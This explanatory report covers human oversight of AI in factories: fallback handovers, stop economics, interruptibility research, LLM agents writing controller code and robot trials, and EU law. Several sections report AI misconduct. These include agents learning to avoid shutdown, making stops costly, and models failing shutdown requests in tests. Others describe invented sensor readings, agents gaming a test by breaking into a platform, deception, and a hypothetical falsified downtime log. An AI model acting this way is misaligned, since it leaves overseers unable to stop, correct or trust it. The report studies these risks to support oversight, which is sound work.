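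valve = 3 × error + 0.1 × sum of errors

The controller last ran a month ago, when the sum was 390. If it takes over now, it will set the valve to 6 + 39 = 45%, and the steam supply will drop abruptly. It would be worse if the controller had kept adding up the error every second while the AI was in charge. After an hour the sum would have grown by 7,200, and the valve would open fully.

Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which makes the idle controller follow the real valve. At the handover, they set the sum so that the formula gives the valve's current position. Here the sum is 560, since 6 + 56 = 62. The valve doesn't move at first, and the controller then corrects the temperature gradually.

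The setpoint should also change gradually when the fallback takes over. If the AI has been running an oven at 172 °C and the fallback's setpoint is 180 °C, the setpoint should start at 172 °C and rise slowly. If the AI coordinates steam, feed and cooling but the fallback has a separate loop for each, all three loops have to take over together, and the process has to be in a condition they can handle. Staff can test this by switching to the fallback on an ordinary day. If people are the fallback, they need enough practice to run the process by hand.

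A handover can happen without anyone asking for it, for example when the AI runs on a distant server and the connection fails. Under the European Union's regulation, such a failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and in particular must not keep a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. A plant with a remote AI would therefore do well to keep its fallback on site and set a limit on how long the valves may hold their last positions.

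### Restarting

The tower at Texas City overflowed while workers were restarting it. During a restart, temperatures and levels are far from their usual values, some alarms may be off or already sounding, and staff do by hand what the control system normally does. OSHA warns that pressure to resume work can lead people to skip startup steps or fail to notice where their colleagues are.

A stopped machine can restart without anyone deciding to restart it. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned a dirty light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue its program, and the robot struck the worker. Under ISO's standard, releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine, but that worker had apparently not used one. The European Union's regulation generally requires someone to start a machine deliberately, but it lets a machine in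 automatic mode restart by itself if this doesn't create a hazard. For an AI-run line, much would depend on how the company shows that restarting creates no hazard.

Restarts are also a weakness of learned controllers, because a plant that restarts twice a year provides very few examples to train on, and a simulator that is accurate in normal running may be inaccurate for a cold, half-empty vessel. It makes sense to let people or a fixed program restart the process, and to hand control to the AI only once conditions return to the range it was trained on.

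### When is it right to stop?

Nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop, but people do have to weigh them when they stop a line for financial reasons, as is often the case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a line costs €20,000, including the restart. An operator sees signs of a fault and estimates a 5% chance that the fault is real. A real fault will cost €1 million if the line keeps running. The expected loss from carrying on is 0.05 × €1 million = €50,000, so the operator should stop, assuming that stopping prevents the loss. Stopping has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%.

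Nineteen out of 20 such stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. Twenty stops cost €400,000 and on average prevent one loss of €1 million, so the policy is worth its cost. But if a manager asks after each stop whether there really was a fault, the answer will usually be no, and after a few of these conversations the operator will start waiting for better evidence before stopping the line.

Toyota's assembly lines avoid much of this problem. Any worker who sees something wrong can pull a cord or press a button to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, and stops there only if the worker and team leader haven't fixed the fault. Toyota's reputation for quality suggests that the practice does no harm, but the company combines it with many other practices, so its record doesn't show how much the cord contributes.

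Checking a suspected fault before stopping the line can still save money. Suppose the fault has a 5% chance of being real, a stop costs €20,000, and a quick check costs €1,000 and always shows whether the fault is real. Checking first and stopping only if necessary costs €1,000 + 0.05 × €20,000 = €2,000 on average, instead of €20,000. It is then worth calling for a check even when the chance of a fault is only about 0.1%. This works only if the fault does little damage during the check. On a fast chemical process, there may be no time for one.

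Workers also need to know that they don't have to ask permission before switching to the fallback. The operators who phoned during the Yokkaichi trial had a working switch but apparently weren't sure they were allowed to use it. A plant could tell operators in advance that they may switch whenever they are worried, and that nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

An AI whose objective counts downtime but not the €1 million loss will keep the line running, even if the chance of a fault is 50%. In its calculation, stopping costs €20,000 and continuing costs nothing. Adding the €1 million to its objective may not help, because the AI would have few records of the fault to learn from, as with the weak glue joints. The simpler solution is to let people and independent checks stop the line regardless of the AI's objective.

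### Could an AI learn to avoid being stopped?

An AI that gets less reward whenever someone stops it might learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. When the robot works outside, it rains half the time, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Outdoor work then brings only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners want it to carry boxes.

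A robot can learn to avoid being stopped without any information about its stop switch, because it only has to learn which situations tend to come before a stop. This could be hard to spot in a factory. If operators stop a machine whenever a vibration reading rises, an AI might learn to run the machine at speeds where the sensor picks up less vibration, even if those speeds wear out the bearing faster.

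Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if interruptions don't permanently bias it, so that it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the system scores its actions. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in one term:

Q-learning: score = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: score = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

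Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an action earns 1 point, carrying on afterwards is worth 10, stopping is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives the action a score of 10 whether or not an operator then stops the machine. Sarsa gives it 10 if the machine carries on and 1 if the operator stops it. If the operator stops it half the time, the average is 5.5, and Sarsa may learn to avoid the action. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator forced.

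The result depends on strong assumptions, including a correct reward, which would exclude the AI that ignores the €1 million loss. For these two algorithms, the proof also requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from the others, and it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. The system must also keep exploring, so the method lets some stop commands fail during learning, though less and less often. No factory could accept such failures in a real emergency stop, but they would do no harm in a simulator.

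Other algorithms may need different fixes. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which adjust a controller's behaviour directly, are not safely interruptible by default, but a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

A factory can avoid most of the problem by finishing the controller's training before installing it, because it then can't learn from being stopped. The problem returns if engineers later retrain it on plant records that include stops. Orseau and Armstrong also leave planned stops for future work. A system that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it might start a six-hour batch an hour before scheduled maintenance.

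### A reason to accept the switch

The second theoretical result is about a system that would want to leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it isn't sure how much its action is worth to them. If U is that worth, and switching off is worth 0, then

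value of acting = E[U]

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

where E is the average over what the robot considers possible. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because the person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.

Suppose the line from before has a 1% chance of a fault. Keeping it running saves €20,000 if there is no fault and loses €980,000 if there is one, an average gain of €10,000. If the AI waits for an engineer who knows whether there is a fault, the average gain rises to 0.99 × €20,000 = €19,800. An AI with the same goals as the company would leave the decision to the engineer.

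The benefit of waiting depends on the engineer being right. If the engineer stopped the line at random half the time, waiting would be worth only €5,000, and the AI would do better to ignore them. A delay that cost more than €9,800 would also outweigh the benefit. The AI must also be uncertain about its objective. If it is sure the objective is correct, it gains nothing by waiting and has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. But designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is too uncertain becomes less useful, especially when it has many options.

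The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of an operator facing thousands of sensor readings. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI has a program for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the program suits, but only the user knows which version is installed. If the AI always asks before running the program, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only when the program suits the newer version and otherwise runs it without asking, because a mismatch does little damage when the program suits the older version. So even an AI with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational user may sometimes act without asking. Giving the user more information can even make the AI ask less often.

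Researchers have proposed several ways around this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a set of objectives that guarantees an agent will accept shutdown in a version of the game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right behaviour depends on the circumstances, and would allow an AI to encourage people to shut it down when carrying on would be catastrophic. That would suit a factory, where an AI that noticed a fault first should be able to ask for a stop.

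The two main results don't describe an ordinary factory optimiser very well. Its engineers give it a fixed objective, such as energy cost per unit, and it doesn't treat that objective as uncertain. The plant is protected because the optimiser can set valves and speeds but can't operate the stop switch.

### Resisting a stop, or making it expensive

Yokogawa's account of Yokkaichi, the best-documented industrial case, contains no sign that the AI resisted being stopped. But *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests on seven language models, which failed to comply with shutdown requests in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting.

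In a factory, an AI is more likely to make stopping expensive than to resist being stopped. Suppose a factory keeps an hour's worth of parts between an oven and the assembly line. Stopping the oven for 30 minutes costs €2,000, and assembly keeps running on the stored parts. An AI then cuts the store to five minutes' worth, which saves €300 a day. The same stop now also leaves assembly idle for 25 minutes at €720 a minute, which raises the total cost to €20,000.

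If a fault could cause a €1 million loss, operators should previously have stopped the oven at a 0.2% chance of a fault, but with the smaller store they should wait until the chance reaches 2%. The stop button still works, but the AI has given them a good reason to use it less. Counting downtime in the AI's objective may not prevent this, because the smaller store still saves money overall if the oven stops less than once in 60 days.

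The AI would have had the same reason to shrink the store if the oven had no stop button. A system that resisted being stopped would behave differently because it expected someone to stop it, for instance by hiding a reading that usually leads to a stop. Engineers could look for this by comparing how the system behaves in a simulator when it can be stopped and when it can't.

To guard against the AI resisting a stop, a plant needs a switch that the AI can't reach and a training method that doesn't penalise it for being stopped. To limit the cost of stops, the plant needs to restrict what the AI may change, for example by requiring it to keep at least 30 minutes' worth of parts after the oven. Managers could also estimate the cost of an unplanned stop every month and investigate any increase.

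## What changes when language-model agents plan the work and direct robots?

Each controller described so far has only one job. The AI on the Yokkaichi column, for example, reads a fixed set of instruments and moves two valves. A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software tools that let it act. If a supervisor typed "run the Hamburg order first and use up the old connectors", the agent would look up the order, check the stock, change the schedule and perhaps write a new program for one of the machines.

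This flexibility makes the agent hard to test. The engineers at Yokkaichi could test their controller under most of the conditions in which the column would run, but nobody can list every sentence a supervisor might type. A company can test only a sample of requests, and much of an agent's value comes from handling requests outside that sample.

An agent's results also depend on the software around the model. Zhu and Cai treat the two as one system, because changing the commands a model can use may change its results even if the model stays the same. So if the supplier updates either one after a factory tests the agent, the factory has an untested agent.

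### From an order to a moving robot

Suppose a customer emails a factory an order for 400 pumps with a new connector, due on Friday. One agent reads the email and plans the work, and a second writes the program for the assembly cell. A robot then fits the connectors, using a vision-language-action model that generates the robot's movements from camera images and an instruction such as "push the connector into the lid".

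| Step | An error that could enter | Who or what could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the order | The agent takes the part number from an old drawing in the same email | A planner who opens the drawings |
| Planning | The agent checks the stock in three of four warehouses | A planner, or a script that checks all four |
| Writing the program | The program waits half a second for the gripper to close, without checking that it has closed | An engineer, or a simulator that varies the closing time |
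| Moving the robot | The robot bends a pin as it pushes the connector in | A force sensor, or an electrical test of the finished pump |
| Reporting | The agent counts the commands it sent, not the pumps that came out | A counter at the end of the line |

The wrong part number would probably do the most damage, because the later checks compare the work with the plan and would miss an error in the plan itself, leaving the customer to find it. The plan could still be feasible, the program could run, and the robot could fit the connector firmly. Even the electrical test would pass if an engineer had set it up from the same part number.

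### Answering questions and running a line

Agents can make mistakes even when they only look up information. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with access to software that monitors ultrasonic welding, which joins battery parts by vibration. The agents had to answer questions such as which of eight welds showed the most worn tool. Each model tried six questions three times, for a total of 18 attempts per model. Three Anthropic models answered correctly in all 54 of their attempts, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 17 of 18. The older GPT-4.1 was correct in 7 of 18, and its smaller version in 12.

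The researchers then repeated four of the questions and traced the cause of each of the 15 failures. The monitoring software had returned correct values every time, but the agents had mishandled them. In nine cases, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading any. The software kept only the last one in memory, and the agent named the first weld on the list. A technician would have had no reason to doubt the answer, because it was a real weld number. When the researchers allowed GPT-4.1 only one command at a time, it answered all 60 questions correctly, up from 25. The model had not changed, so the result supports Zhu and Cai's point about the surrounding software.

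In one failure, o4-mini made up sensor readings and passed them to a tool that takes no input. It got an error message on seven of eight calls and gave an answer anyway. This was plain from the log, but someone who saw only the answer would not have known.

A short script could have answered all six questions perfectly, and a script is better for a question that staff ask every morning. The agent's advantage is that nobody has to write a script for each new question.

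Agents can also run the equipment themselves. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents turned 50 plain-language requests into sequences of machine operations, and 88% of the sequences achieved their purpose. That is impressive for a system that nobody programmed for those requests, but six of the 50 still failed.

Köhle, Anicic and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested agents on harder problems in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026). They simulated a small demonstration factory in which a conveyor carries plates between six stations, two of which put wooden blocks on the plates. They compared three arrangements: a single agent in charge of everything, a coordinator that gave orders to an agent at each station, and station agents that sent messages to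 one another. They ran each arrangement ten times on each of nine challenges.

All three completed the five routine orders every time. The differences appeared when the researchers added faults that set off no alarm.

| Hidden fault | Single agent | Coordinator | Agents messaging one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| One station has only defective blocks | 100% | 20% | 90% |
| One station reports success but places no blocks | 100% | 70% | 100% |
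| Part of the conveyor reports success but doesn't move the plate | 40% | 100% | 50% |

A fixed program would have failed at all three unless an engineer had foreseen the fault. The agents had no instructions for such faults, yet in many runs they worked out what was wrong and used another station or sent the plate the other way round. This ability is the best argument for putting agents in factories. Each figure comes from ten runs, so the difference between 70% and 100% could easily be chance, but the difference between 20% and 100% is much too large for that.

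The failures would have been costly on a real line. In most runs with the defective blocks, the coordinator kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out, after about 17 minutes. Separate software also helped the agents by tracking every plate and offering only the commands that were physically possible at that moment. The model was small enough to run on one graphics card, so a stronger one might do better.

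### Programs that pass their tests

An agent can write a program for a machine's controller to run, so an engineer can read the program before the machine moves. But models are still unreliable at writing these programs when several operations depend on each other.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, had models write controller programs for 100 tasks and ran each program in a simulated plant under several conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but in only 25% of the hard ones, where separate jobs had to share equipment. Its programs also broke safety rules in 65% of the hard cases that involved positioning equipment and 32% of those that involved handling material, for example by moving equipment without the required interlock.

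The half-second wait in the table above resembles one of the paper's examples. A program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift goes up without the part. The commands are in the right order, so the program looks correct on a quick reading. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's programs passed a basic check of their format and connections, yet 37% of the cases run with those programs ended in failure or a safety violation.

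Kim, Lee and colleagues tried four published methods for having the AI check its own work, and none gave consistently better results in the plant. In one case, a program had to hand a part to a receiving device. The program wouldn't release the part until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver couldn't confirm until the program released it. The AI had written the same mistake into the checks, so the program passed them and then got stuck permanently.

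Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, found a similar gap with 301 smaller tasks. Many times a second, a controller reads its inputs, calculates, and sets its outputs, a cycle called a scan. Of 9,632 attempts using eight models, 84% produced a program that the controller's software could translate and build, but only 72% produced one with the right outputs after every scan. When the models wrote programs directly, they succeeded at 87% of the tasks whose correct solution took up to 20 lines, but only 49% of those that took more than 80.

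Their most useful result for a factory is that checking only the final outputs missed 98 of 157 faulty programs. In one of these programs, a set of four signals was wrong for two scans before a reset corrected it. If one of those signals had opened a valve, it would have done so at the wrong moment, and the end-of-test report would have shown no fault. Chen, Hu and colleagues raised the average success rate from 75% to 83% by having each model write five programs and choose between them using tests it had written beforehand. They acknowledge that a model can still build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the programs.

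These figures are for programs produced without an engineer, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so a factory might well do better today. No one has compared the *PLCWorld* simulator with physical equipment. But a more capable model won't necessarily fix a shared misreading, because it may misread an ambiguous instruction just as consistently.

### Robots that follow instructions

Siemens tried a vision-language-action model on the floor of its Erlangen factory. The robot had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and tuck it into a box beside the product so that the lid would close. The team further trained a general-purpose model on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of a person steering the arms by remote control (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*).

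The results "did not meet expectations". The paper gives no success rate, but its failure figures imply an upper limit. In each of the two final trials without simplifications, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, and the reported share of each failure type is possible only if at least 13 attempts failed, so the robot succeeded at most about 57% of the time. In 23% of the failures, the robot picked up more than one bag. In 65%, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. People shake such a bag to settle its contents, but the team had to drop that step, partly because the model has no memory and performed repeated movements poorly.

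A more conventional design did far better on a different job. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), Kim, Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot that their employer, Neuromeka, built to insert and solder cables on a live motor production line. A fixed program set the order of the steps, and learned controllers handled only the parts that vary, such as guiding a bendy cable into a hole. With less than 20 minutes of training data for each task, the robot ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes, made 108 motors and succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations.

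The robot inserted 99.4% of the cables successfully, with two failures. If those were on different motors, 98.1% of the motors were free of faults. Both failures happened because the software registered a cable as fully inserted too early, and the cable later came out. This resembles the error in Köhle and colleagues' simulation, where a conveyor wrongly reported moving a plate. A person still visited every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away motors, and could test finished motors between visits.

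An engineer at Neuromeka could tell which step had failed and which controller was responsible. A model that does everything from camera image to movement has fewer separate parts to check when something goes wrong. The two cases don't prove that the conventional design is better, though, because transparent bags in a pile may be harder to handle than cables.

Such models are also sensitive to their surroundings. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) found that every model it tested in simulation did worse when researchers changed the background or moved the objects. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a model could steer an arm into a worker's space if it misinterprets an instruction or detects an object that isn't there. It identifies the central question for factories as whether safety-certified control layers can constrain these models.

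### What humanoid trials show

Several carmakers and electronics firms are trying humanoid robots, usually to move parts. Nearly all the figures on these trials come from the companies. The 2026 review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* notes that success rates for industrial systems are self-reported "under company-defined conditions".

Xiaomi has at least published a bad result alongside a better one. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that two humanoids completed about 90% of their tasks in a three-hour trial at its electric-car plant in March. Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* reports that the rate later rose to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers. The improvement took four months. Xiaomi did not say how fast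 the robot was working by then or how much of the work it did by itself, according to humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*.

A humanoid robot called HMND 01 moved containers at Erlangen. Siemens reports 60 moves an hour, more than 8 hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. On its community site, Siemens says the robot ran autonomously for more than 30 minutes continuously, so the uptime figure is not evidence that it worked a whole shift without help.

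BMW's trial in Spartanburg, in the United States, was longer. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for 30,000 cars, according to Assembly Magazine. The targets were 99% correct placement and no human interventions during a shift. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs. Here's the ROI* reports that correct placement exceeded 99%. At exactly 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts, or three for every 100 cars.

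The highest figure is for the AgiBot G2, which puts tablets into test equipment at a Chinese electronics factory. IIoT World reports a success rate above 99.9% and 310 tablets an hour. It also reports a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds, which would allow only about 185 an hour at one tablet per cycle, so the robot may handle more than one at a time.

Success rates are easier to compare when converted to time between failures. The table assumes that Xiaomi's robot kept its March pace of one task every 76 seconds and that people work at that pace too.

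| Trial | Reported success rate | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, March | 90.2% | 13 minutes |
| Xiaomi, four months later | 98% | About an hour |
| Xiaomi's human workers | 99% | About 2 hours |
| HMND 01 at Erlangen | Above 90% | More than 10 minutes |
| AgiBot G2 | Above 99.9% | More than 3 hours |

A robot may drop a part and pick it up again without help, so the number of interventions matters more for staffing than the number of failures. *Habilis-β* (2026) suggests a sensible way to count interventions. The robot repeats its task for an hour, and researchers record an intervention whenever it fails to finish within a time limit or an operator has to stop it. If factories published that number, buyers could work out how many robots one person can look after, which would not be many if each robot failed every 13 minutes.

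The machinery also breaks, and better models won't fix worn parts. IIoT World reports that the forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often at BMW. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a dissertation based on work with five humanoid and two-legged robots, calls hardware reliability a persistent bottleneck.

### Do the failures of frontier models carry over?

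The failures so far look like ordinary mistakes, but the most capable models have also behaved in ways that are harder to call mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In September, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters.

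Such behaviour is also becoming harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A planner who reads an agent's explanation of a schedule relies on it to match how the agent produced the schedule.

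There are good reasons to expect some of this in factories. Companies build industrial agents on the same families of models, as the welding and controller-code experiments did, so the agents inherit whatever tendencies those models acquired in training. Factories also score nearly everything, including scrap, downtime and late deliveries. Suppose an agent must keep unplanned downtime below 2% and can edit the downtime log. It could meet the target by recording a 40-minute breakdown as planned maintenance. The false entry would move no equipment and trigger no alarm, and it would make the monthly report look better. This is the problem of a bad proxy again, except that the agent can change the measurement as well as the process.

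But a factory agent usually has far fewer options than one operating freely on a computer network. Köhle and colleagues' agents could only choose from a short list of machine commands. Physical checks are also hard to deceive with text, because what an agent writes about a pallet doesn't change the weight measured by a scale at the end of the line. And a production schedule often takes hours to carry out, which gives people time to notice anything odd.

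OpenAI's agents also differ in their training, which rewarded high scores on tests. A factory that only gives an agent its targets in words isn't training it to reach them, so the pressure to game those particular targets is probably weaker. That would change if the agent were later trained on the company's production figures.

None of the industrial experiments described here reported an agent deliberately deceiving anyone, but they weren't designed to look for deception, so this is weak evidence. A badly formed command is a simpler explanation than deception for the readings o4-mini invented, especially as the agent didn't try to hide the errors. For now, ordinary mistakes are probably the more common danger. Deliberate gaming is most plausible where one agent does the work and also produces the figures people use to judge it, and a factory can avoid that arrangement fairly easily.

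Agents' permissions may not stay narrow, though. An agent that writes controller programs can make a machine do anything the controller can make it do. Zhu and Cai conclude that there is stronger evidence that agents have gained more access to tools and equipment than that anyone can verify what they do with it.

### What approval of a plan can catch

Most companies that use such agents say that a person approves the plan, as at Erlangen. In the invented pump factory, the planner might see "400 pumps, connector C-118, line 2, Wednesday 6.00, no other order late". A good planner would notice that line 2 is due for maintenance on Wednesday. The planner could notice the wrong connector only by opening the customer's drawing, and the summary gives little reason to do that. The planner would miss the half-second wait because it is in the program, which the planner never sees.

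A digital twin would catch other errors, such as two robots colliding or a station running out of parts. Machine Design reports that Siemens tests robots virtually at Erlangen before the real ones move, which avoids costly crashes. Whether a twin catches the half-second wait depends on its settings. If the simulated gripper always closes in 0.3 seconds, the program passes. If the engineers let the closing time vary between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, as a real gripper's might, the lift will sometimes leave the part behind and the test will fail. The *PLCWorld* simulator also varies response times, but it doesn't model contact forces, so it would miss the bent pin.

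The planner and the twin would probably both miss the wrong part number because they start from the agent's reading of the order, so somebody has to check the customer's own documents. An engineer could write the acceptance test from the drawing before the agent writes the program, and check the outputs throughout the test, not only at the end. This takes time, but it makes the checks independent of the program, unlike those that let the stuck handover pass in *PLCWorld*.

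Köhle and colleagues suggest taking the agents out of live control. An agent would work out a sequence in the simulator, and an engineer would review the finished program before it ran on real machines. The program would behave the same way every time, but the factory would lose the agents' ability to find a way around a broken conveyor, which was their most impressive result. A factory might keep some of that ability by pausing the line when a fault appears and letting the agent propose a new route for a person to approve.

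In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies also favor AI that makes recommendations over AI that controls equipment directly. They warn that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions, but this warning is not legally binding.

Safety decisions are hard to separate from ordinary control when an agent writes controller programs. A rule about when a lift may enter a shared area is part of ordinary control code, but it is also a safety rule if a technician might be standing there. GPT-5.5 broke rules of this kind in about a third to two-thirds of the hard *PLCWorld* cases. The plant therefore needs a separate safety system whose program the agent can't edit, and an engineer has to decide which areas it covers.

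The normal approval procedure also depends on new programs arriving no faster than people can write them. Suppose an engineer needs 45 minutes to check a new controller program properly, and the plant used to get two a week. An agent could write 12 a day, which would take the engineer nine hours to check. The company then has to limit the agent to the number of programs its engineers can read, or accept that the engineers will approve programs they haven't read.

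## What does the law require of those who supervise AI in factories?

Most legal duties belong to companies. Machine makers must build machines that people can operate and stop safely, and employers must protect their workers whatever controls the line. Few rules anywhere set out what the person supervising the AI must know or do.

The European Union has the most detailed rules, and it changed them in 2026. Its Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, with or without AI. Its AI Act covers AI systems and sets the strictest requirements for those it classifies as high-risk. As of December 2026, the parts of both laws that matter most to factories have not yet taken effect.

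### Machines that keep learning

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that had gaps on AI and robotics, as the European Union acknowledges in the regulation's preamble.

The new law has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The maker must assess the hazards of the machine as sold and those that could arise as its behaviour develops in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. For example, if an AI is allowed to choose a robot's speed, the maker must work out beforehand which speeds are safe and prevent the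 AI from choosing any others.

Two requirements deal with problems that Bainbridge described in 1983. Designers must minimize operators' fatigue and stress, and one of the principles they must consider is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also give operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why. But "where relevant" gives the maker a lot of discretion, and the law has no test of whether an explanation helps.

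Most makers assess their own machines and declare that the machines comply. For a short list of products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part, for instance by examining the design or the maker's whole quality system. The list includes safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It would cover a camera that learns to recognise people and stops a robot, but not an AI that only plans the robot's path, because that AI doesn't perform a safety function.

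The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", which could cause arguments. Engineers often train a model before they install it and don't change it afterwards. If a camera with a fixed model doesn't count as self-evolving, it may instead fall under the category of devices that detect people. Makers of those devices can do the assessment themselves if they follow published standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

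### A supervisor, but only for machines that move around

The Machinery Regulation defines a "supervisor" as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines such as driverless carts that travel and work without an operator's constant involvement.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and working area. The link must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need action. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the link is inactive.

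This is the law's clearest rule about human oversight, and it is fairly modest. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. Nothing limits how many carts one person may supervise, although waiting times rise steeply once that person is busy for most of an hour. The rule doesn't cover stationary equipment. On the invented bracket line, a driverless cart that carried brackets to the oven would need a supervisory function, but the AI that chose the oven's temperature would not.

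### What changed in July 2026

Under the original AI Act, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to meet the Act's requirements directly, as well as those of machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly.

In exchange, Article 3 of the new law orders the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 3 identifies the AI Act duties only by number, as Section 2 of Chapter III and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. They are explained in plain terms below.

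| Part of the AI Act | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life |
| Article 10 | Use suitable data for training and testing |
| Article 11 | Keep technical documentation |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Make the system record events, and keep the records |
| Article 13 | Give users the information they need to understand its output |
| Article 14 | Make effective human oversight possible |
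| Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 17 | Run a quality management system |
| Article 72 | Monitor the system after selling it |
| Article 73 | Report serious incidents |

Human oversight is therefore on the list, and a British government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) also includes it among the requirements that machinery law will take over. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

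The list leaves out the duty that matters most to supervisors. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a company that uses high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The operators at Yokkaichi seemed unsure whether they had the authority to stop the AI. Article 26 is in Section 3 of the chapter, so Article 3 doesn't require the Commission to carry it over. The duty would also fit poorly in the Machinery Regulation, which covers how companies design and build machines and leaves rules about using them to national governments.

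General workplace law partly fills this gap. Under an EU directive from 1989, employers must protect workers' safety in every aspect related to work, and must train them. An employer who put an untrained person in charge of a dangerous AI-run machine would probably break that law. But the directive predates such systems by decades and doesn't mention the authority to overrule them.

The AI Act also imposes an "AI literacy" duty, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 softened. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Read literally, the amended Act applies this duty to an ordinary scheduling tool but not to high-risk AI in machinery, which is probably unintended.

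### Which factory AI counts as high-risk

All of this depends on how the law classifies the AI. An AI system that is part of a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product is of a kind that needs independent assessment. The second condition is met even if the maker may skip that assessment because it follows published standards.

In July 2026, lawmakers narrowed the first condition so that AI is not a safety component if a company uses it solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, convenience or quality control. But any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose.

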